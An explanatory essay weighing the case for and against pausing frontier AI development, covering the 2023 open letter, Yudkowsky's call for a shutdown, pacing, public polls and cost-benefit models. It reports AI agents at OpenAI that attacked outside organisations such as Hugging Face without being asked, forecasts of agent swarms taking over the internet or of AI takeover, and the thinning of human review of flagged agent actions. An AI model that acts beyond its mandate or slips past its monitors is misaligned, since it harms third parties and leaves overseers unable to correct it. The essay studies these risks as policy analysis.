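# Pausing Frontier AI Development: The Case For and Against, and How Different Traditions Argue for Restraint

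## What would a pause in frontier AI development stop?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Besides answering questions in a chat window, these models now write software and carry out long tasks on computers. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and executives have argued that developers should slow or pause this work because nobody yet knows how to ensure that much more capable systems will do what people intend. Opponents reply that a pause would delay large benefits, let less careful rivals take the lead, or address a danger that may not exist.

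The argument became public in 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The phrase "pause AI" has circulated since then, but it can refer to quite different restrictions. A halt to training would leave every existing chatbot running, while a halt to new releases would still let developers train any model they liked privately.

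### How developers make a frontier model, and where they could stop

Frontier AI development begins with chips, specialised processors that perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers connect tens of thousands of them in data centres. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. Anyone who controls the supply of chips can therefore hold back every later stage of development. In October 2026 Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen colleagues proposed that, for about ten years, manufacturers make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. The chips already in data centres would need separate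 supervision, so a stop at this stage would take effect slowly, though it would also be slow to undo.

Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, the model produces a guess at the next fragment (a "token"), and the program shifts every parameter slightly so that the right answer becomes more probable. After trillions of repetitions the model can continue almost any text in a plausible way. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb for it is

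C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to produce each guess and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text thus needs around 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this before a run begins, which is why so many proposals for a pause take the form of a ceiling on compute. The weakness of a fixed ceiling is that training methods improve: a few years later, the same number of operations buys a more capable model.

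Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check (such as a program's tests) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This stage turns a model that continues text into an assistant, or into an agent that works through a long task by itself. Developers can apply it to a model they already have, so capabilities could keep rising under a rule that banned only new pretraining runs.

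The last stage is release, to the public or to selected customers, either through the developer's own servers or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. A government can intervene at this stage too. In the week of the 2023 letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models. Such an order protects the public from a product but doesn't restrict how the developer uses the model in-house, which matters more now than it did in 2023. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay, summarised by The Indian Express, that companies increasingly use AI systems to help build the next ones. He sees this as the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems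 design and build their own successors.

### Pause, pacing, moratorium, prohibition, renunciation

Proposals for restraint differ, and people mix up the terms for them. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, with a date or a condition for resuming. One company can pause by itself. A moratorium is a pause that a rule or an agreement imposes on everyone it covers.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The term comes from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he said he was not asking for a halt to training. He hoped slowing down might add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

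A conditional prohibition bans an activity until someone shows that stated conditions have been met. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on AI that greatly exceeds human performance until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Permanent renunciation means giving up the technology for good.

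| Kind of restraint | What stops | Whom it binds | What triggers the stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A defined activity, such as training above a certain size | Whoever agrees to it, perhaps a single developer | A developer's own decision, a warning sign or an agreement | A date or a stated condition |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly | Developers who accept a common limit, or whom a law covers | A judgement that safety work has fallen behind | Safety work catching up |
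| Moratorium | A defined activity, as in a pause | Everyone under the rule, willing or not | A law, an order or a treaty | A date or condition written into the rule |
| Conditional prohibition | Building a named kind of system, such as superintelligence | Everyone under the rule | Adoption of the ban, usually before the system exists | Proof that the conditions hold |
| Permanent renunciation | The technology itself | Everyone who joins, and those who come after them | A judgement that no safeguard would be enough | Nothing, unless people go back on it |

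The camps differ more sharply in the last column than in the first. A six-month pause ends after six months, whether or not anyone has used the time well, and those who want to extend it must then make the case, whereas a conditional prohibition requires those who want to build to make theirs. Pacing requires an agreed way to measure speed, and outsiders can more easily tell whether a training run is happening than whether capabilities are growing too fast.

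### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The open letter is dated 22 March and became public about a week later, after a copy leaked on social media before the embargo ended. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nongovernmental organisations.

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The request therefore combined two kinds of restraint from the table, a voluntary pause and a compulsory one as a fallback. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols,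 independently audited and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". People could continue to use existing systems, and laboratories could continue making them more accurate, transparent and reliable.

The threshold was a weakness because "more powerful than GPT-4" didn't specify how to measure power, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used to train GPT-4. The institute later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some level of compute, since most researchers regarded compute as a good proxy for power, but it named no figure. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to choose the threshold itself.

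More than 1,000 people had signed by the time the first press reports appeared, and the count on the institute's page is now 31,810. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some early names were false, so the institute tightened its checks. More importantly, Communications of the ACM noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not sign, so most of the people who could have carried out the request had not joined it.

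Critics objected within days. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". According to Fortune (2023), he argued that only governments could enforce it, and that governments set a terrible precedent when they pause technologies they do not understand. The signatories had also named governments as the fallback, so they and Ng largely agreed about enforcement but disagreed about whether government action would help or do new harm. Ng and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against the pause in an online discussion that thousands of people watched and VentureBeat covered.

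In Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, argued that a pause would let China gain an advantage and would delay large economic and social benefits. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. That is a fair reply about rivals, but it is hard to square with the rest of the plan, because the institute conceded that the regulatory measures it wanted would take longer than six months. It hoped that in the meantime the racing companies would begin to coordinate, and that the pause would help build the political will for those measures.

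A third group thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, and the researchers who wrote that paper promptly objected. Their statement, published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), said that AI is already causing harm and that the people and companies deploying it are responsible. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. But by the institute's own account, a pause on training larger models would not affect systems already on the market, which were the systems that concerned these critics.

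Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. In May, he told a US Senate hearing that the company had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within the next six months, according to an update to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). This looked like what the signatories had asked for, but it only described one company's schedule, with no commitment or outside check, and Google expected to release its own new system, Gemini, later that year.

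No laboratory paused in response to the letter. By September, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and the letter's organiser, was speaking of "slowing down" AI and looking to a coming British summit on AI safety, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, conceded that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up". The admission is credible because he had good reason to present the campaign as a success. He contrasted this with government activity: a US executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at the summit and the European Union's AI Act. The letter may have helped create the mood for some of this, but Aguirre did not show that it caused any of it, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021.

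### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the danger lies in AI that becomes smarter than humans, and that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. Getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, and that the first serious attempt would have to succeed because a failure would kill everyone.

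He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years to offset improvements in training methods. He did not name a date or a test for lifting the moratorium, but he wrote that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, so he was not proposing to give up the technology permanently.

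Yudkowsky differed most from the open letter's signatories on enforcement. They said only that governments should step in. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war in doing so. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear first strikes. Two days later he denied this and said he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He granted that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a partial precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt any of his proposals.

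All of this depends on Yudkowsky's premise that a sufficiently powerful AI, built under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone. The article states this premise forcefully but argues for it only briefly. A reader who puts the chance at one in twenty might well support a pause but refuse to risk a war over it. Yudkowsky recognized this and said he had been blunt about force partly so that people could argue that his proposal's harms outweighed its benefits.

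### Main calls for restraint since 2023

The partial pauses by AI companies in 2026, and a statement by their employees that year, are part of the same history as these public calls and proposals.

- 22 March 2023 (public about a week later): The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky calls in TIME for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs.
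- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma founds the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht.
- 30 May 2023: More than 350 researchers and executives, Altman among them, sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported; it does not ask for a pause.
- Autumn 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional prohibition.
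- September 2026: Amodei proposes pacing the frontier, and Altman says that he agrees.
- October 2026: Fithian, Holliday and colleagues propose a ten-year pause built into the chips themselves.

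## Why do some people argue that development should slow or stop?

People call for a slowdown or halt for different reasons. Some believe that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. Some say that humanity can recover from a needless delay but not from a catastrophe. Others object that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without asking. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

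### Loss of control

1. AI capabilities are growing quickly, and they will grow faster as AI systems do more of the work of building new ones.
2. Developers' ability to understand, monitor and correct the systems is not growing as fast.
3. A capable enough system that pursues something its developers did not intend, and that they cannot correct, could cause a catastrophe.
4. Slower growth in capabilities would give developers time to catch up.

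If all four premises hold, developers should slow down.

Most of the public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the company's strongest model as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks that figure is somewhat high too.

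Other tests in the same article measure how well models carry out experiments and, separately, how well they choose them. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results on judgement are weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion better 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better about 20% of the time.

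In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its research AI performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Even so, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

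All of these figures come from a company reporting on itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought it offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR saw problems with the survey's sample and framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked with internal data for 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It was confident that faster growth in training compute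 was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

This finding matters because sceptics could previously say that nobody had shown a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It is still shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to repeat the analysis.

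Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive, yet progress had only about doubled. Both can be true if AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes half of the work twelve times faster, for example, the whole goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. (Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.) The staff may also be overestimating their gains.

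#### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

A doubled pace is not yet a runaway. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired nobody else and bought no more chips. In their basic model this happens when

s + a × b > 1

A 1% improvement in algorithms changes the rate of new improvements by s%. In most industries, s is well below 1 because people find the easy ideas first. A 1% increase in model capability raises the rate of new improvements by a%, and a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models b% more capable. The product a × b is therefore the strength of the loop in which better algorithms lead to better models, which lead to better algorithms.

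Using rough numbers, Cunningham and his co-authors found that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents at about 9%, so the loop was getting stronger but was not self-sustaining. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4.

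Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluding that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, also argued that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, that AI could automate only short stretches of it, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The last point has held up least well, but METR's result does not refute his main claim, because Anthropic's compute was still growing while its progress sped up. Estimates of the shortfall range from less than twofold to five- to tenfold, which mostly shows how poor the data are. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found the evidence in general too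 thin to forecast automated research, or to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance.

#### Can developers still correct what they build?

During internal testing in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside organisations without being asked to, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the agents had worked together against their developer's intentions.

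Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, the other being AI's growing part in building AI. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus finds the incident much less alarming. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he points out that a person at OpenAI launched the test, that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack, and that people can still switch these systems off. He is right that the incident does not show a system beyond human control, but it still supports the second premise, which requires only that a leading developer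 failed to predict what its agents would do and lacked adequate safeguards against it.

Anthropic's own monitoring figures show how scarce human attention has become. Raj reported that around 30,000 agents do research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. The monitor that checks each action before it happens blocked one decision in 47,000 in August. That low rate could mean that the agents behave very well or that the monitor misses things. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed a set of measurements because nobody knows whether oversight will keep up with automated research.

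For now, the danger from the models themselves seems limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The case for slowing down therefore depends on future models.

#### Slow down or stop?

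People who accept most of this argument still disagree about what to do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for everyone to stop. They argue that developers do not write a model's aims into it. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and many different sets of aims could produce that behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, though humans went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. They expect that a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would, without any malice, use the resources that people need to live, and that nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

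Amodei accepts that self-improving AI must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and believes studying them with the extra time could greatly reduce the risk.

They disagree about the fourth premise. Amodei expects that what researchers learn from systems they can correct will carry over to systems they cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons to fail at that step, in which case slower progress only postpones the disaster. In one Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which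 is a small setback for Amodei's view from a single experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, need the much stronger claim that training will almost always produce fatal aims, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence only that it sometimes produces bad ones.

### Irreversibility

The argument from irreversibility does not depend on knowing how likely a catastrophe is, or so its supporters hope.

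1. If developers wait and the danger turns out to be small, they can start again and have lost only time.
2. If they go ahead and the danger turns out to be real, nobody can undo the result.
3. Waiting will teach people more about which of these is true.
4. When one mistake is recoverable and another is not, and more information is on its way, it is wiser to risk the recoverable one.

Philosophers have built several versions of the precautionary principle on reasoning of this kind. In its simplest form one can write it as a comparison. Waiting is worth it if

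(p − q) × L > D

where p is the probability of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, q the probability if they wait first, L the size of the loss and D the cost of the delay. Irreversibility makes L enormous. If waiting brings the probability down from 5% to 4%, it pays as long as the delay costs less than a hundredth of what the catastrophe would.

But L multiplies the difference between p and q, which is zero if people learn nothing and fix nothing while they wait. The left side is then zero too, however large L is. Amodei gives this as his reason for thinking that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter now. So the argument does depend on probabilities, and it needs the same premise about learning that he and Yudkowsky disagree about.

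Delay can also cause irreversible losses, which the claim that it takes "only time" overlooks. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and for people in that position a delay can't be undone. Supporters of restraint can answer that a society survives such losses, however terrible, and can still change its mind, whereas it can't after extinction. That distinction is fair, but supporters who draw it concede that D may be large.

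Delay can also have political effects that are hard to reverse. Anthropic warned that if a slowdown merely let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worry about how frightened politicians would respond. They cite a recently proposed ban on AI data centres that would hold back useful work along with dangerous research. But continuing development might also have effects short of extinction that are hard to reverse. A company that kept its best models to itself while they improved rapidly could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Fist and Khan count this among the serious risks, though they call it speculative.

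Their own proposal is a weaker but more persuasive form of the irreversibility argument. Under it, governments would now take steps they would not regret if the danger proved small, such as requiring companies to disclose how far they have automated their research and developing ways to check what rivals are doing. Anthropic similarly asks that the world have the *option* to slow or pause. Preparing for a pause requires giving up far less than pausing does, so a much smaller probability of catastrophe is enough to justify preparing.

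### Consent

Someone who thinks the danger is modest may still object to who is deciding about it.

1. The development of superintelligence exposes everyone to some risk of death or of losing control over their future.
2. A few companies decide whether to run this risk, and the people exposed have neither agreed to it nor any way to opt out.
3. Nobody may impose a grave risk on others without their agreement or a fair public decision.

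The companies should therefore not continue until the public has had its say, even if they believe the gamble is worth taking.

Much of the support for the first premise comes from AI developers. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, responded to METR's report by saying that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause. Researchers outside the leading companies have tended to give lower figures than Amodei's. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late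 2023, the median answer to a question about the chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent was 5%.

There are no past cases from which to calculate these numbers, and "really, really badly" could include many outcomes less severe than extinction. This vagueness weakens the consent argument less than the other two. A regulator would not let a company operate a reactor with even a 1% chance of destroying the surrounding city, and nobody would accept the operator's optimism as a substitute for permission.

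It is harder to say what would count as permission. Unanimous agreement is impossible, and requiring it would forbid cars and power stations. People have not consented to go without new medicines either. Ghaffary noted that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. That could be seen as the public's decision, made through its government, but he answers to voters in a country with about 4% of the world's population, and the risk is to everybody.

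The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the best-known attempt to turn this argument into a demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". These conditions address the worries about control and consent respectively, so even a system that every expert thought safe would need public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Support from people who agree on so little else is good evidence that the concern crosses party lines. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or how much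 support counts as "strong".

Polls suggest that in the United States the public leans towards caution, but the wording matters.

- *Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025.* On AI beyond human level, 64% said that it should wait until developers prove it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.
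- *Gallup, about 3,100 US adults, spring 2025.* The choice was between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.
- *Pew Research Center, 5,023 US adults, June 2025.* Asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned.

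The institute that commissioned the first poll was campaigning for a ban, and few people would tell an interviewer that they want a dangerous technology before anyone has shown it to be safe. Gallup's question is fairer because it mentions a trade-off, but it concerns rules, not a halt. Pew's question mentions neither a trade-off nor a halt. All three polls came before the Hugging Face incident, and none of these questions covered whether people would still want restraint if other countries carried on. The polls show that the companies lack a mandate to develop AI quickly, but not that a majority would support a worldwide stop.

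### Those who doubt the danger

Yann LeCun, who opposed the 2023 letter, has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly. If he is right, a pause would address a danger that these systems will never pose. Marcus reaches a similar conclusion in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*. He argued that Anthropic's June article demonstrated only faster coding under human control, and that "a faster coding tool will probably not end the world." He also argued that AI able to do anything a person can do will require new ideas.

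In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that the growing amount of AI-written code is evidence of a helpful tool, not "a great leap". He also doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. The company had confidentially filed to go public days before, and alarming claims about a product can also advertise it.

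A company with a motive to exaggerate may still be right, though the suspicion is reasonable. METR's later assessment answers part of the objection, since it measured how fast models improve without relying on lines of code. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, added that someone looking only at released models could still deny a change in pace, because the clearest acceleration is in unreleased ones. Fist and Khan, writing before METR's report, had indeed found no recent speed-up in Epoch's index as of August. The evidence of acceleration weakens the sceptics' case but does not refute it, because the unreleased models might excel on benchmarks and still lack the general competence that Marcus has in mind.

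Even then, LeCun and Marcus may be refuting a stronger claim than the argument for restraint needs. A system could do great harm without matching humans at everything. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith said he saw a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses would kill most people within a decade or two, whether released by a lone individual, a doomsday cult or an AI agent. That scenario requires skill in biology and one bad actor, but not an intelligence explosion.

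Other sceptics object less to the forecasts than to the attention they receive. They include the DAIR researchers who answered the 2023 letter, and they would rather discuss biased decisions, opaque systems and lost jobs, for which there is already evidence. They have a point about proof, since showing that a system has treated someone unfairly does not require a model of recursive self-improvement. Their objection is that public concern is limited and talk of extinction uses it up, which does not contradict any premise of the three arguments.

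Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured what members of the public said after reading a few headlines. The critics have reason to care more about how legislators divide their time and which research gets funded, which the experiments did not measure.

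## Would the time gained be worth what it costs?

The irreversibility argument supports waiting if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy, exceeds the benefits lost during the delay. A rough calculation shows how much a year of delay would have to reduce that chance to be worthwhile.

### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million people, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion, die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. If it arrived a year later, about 31 million more people would die, or 0.38% of everyone alive. Since extinction would kill everyone, the delay breaks even, counting every death equally, if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.38 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.62%.

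A one-year delay moves the whole stream of medical benefits back by a year, so the time needed to test and distribute new medicines hardly changes the calculation. People still lose one full year of the eventual benefit, only later. It matters more whether a pause would delay the medicines at all. A rule against training larger models would leave existing ones running, and Fist and Khan argue that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff and chips to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If existing models could deliver half of the medical gains anyway, the break-even figure would fall to 0.19 points. Amodei, by contrast, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If only frontier progress can achieve that, the figure might be well above 0.38.

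Most people who die in a given year are old. If a cure would give each of them another 10 years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, then each person who died because of the delay would lose a quarter as much life as the average person killed by extinction. If treatments stopped ageing, people who died because of the delay would lose centuries of life, but so would everyone who died in an extinction. The break-even figure would then return to 0.38, or rise to as much as 0.76 if the treatments prevented nearly every death.

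Extinction would also prevent all later births, which would total 130 trillion if humanity otherwise lasted another million years with 130 million births a year. The 31 million deaths from a year's delay would then be worth accepting for a fall in extinction risk of about one in four million. This reasoning would justify very long delays for tiny gains in safety, unless waiting is itself dangerous. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and advanced AI would remove it, each year of delay must reduce the extinction risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

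Some people think the danger of waiting is much greater than that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought a world without AI had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, or about 0.7% a year. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that none of the dangers he has in mind comes close to 50%. His figure also includes severe decline, from which a society might recover, so it can't be used directly as a break-even point. Alexander still thought that short, well-designed pauses could help.

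Each extra year of delay probably reduces the danger by less than the year before. Suppose the danger starts at 10% and each year of work removes a fifth of what remains. The first year reduces it by 2 percentage points, the fifth by about 0.8 and the ninth by about 0.34. If a year's delay is worthwhile only when it reduces the danger by at least 0.38 points, people should wait eight years and then go ahead.

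This kind of calculation cannot prove that a pause is worthwhile, because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point. It does show what each side has to believe. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept the delay if they expect a year's work to remove a tenth of that risk. If they expect it to remove only a fiftieth, they should refuse, unless they give weight to future generations.

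### Models of when to go ahead

Philosophers and economists have analyzed the question more formally. Their answers differ mainly because they count different people's interests and assume the danger comes from different sources.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. He assumed that a technologically mature civilisation could settle the surrounding galaxies and support vast numbers of people there, so every year of delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives. But those galaxies will last for billions of years. Losing 10 million years out of a billion would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. He concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

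Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell also count future generations in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), yet they find that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer. In their model each level of technology carries a certain risk per year. The total risk at a level is

yearly risk × years spent at that level

so a society that moves through a dangerous level twice as fast faces half the risk there. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

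The result holds only if speed adds little to the danger. If doubling the speed of progress quadruples the yearly risk, the total risk doubles even though the period of danger is half as long. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for this exception, and people who want to pace frontier AI think it applies, because a developer in a hurry has less time to test each system. The model also treats technology as a whole, whereas a pause would slow one technology while vaccines or pandemic monitoring could keep improving.

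*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the ongoing risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, even for humanity as a whole. In the model, people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer but might kill it. In his main example, AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society should stop when

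v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Here g/δ is 10. Jones puts v at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer, because luxuries add less and less to a life while more years in which to enjoy them stay valuable. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone is dead. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, having run a total risk of about 4%.

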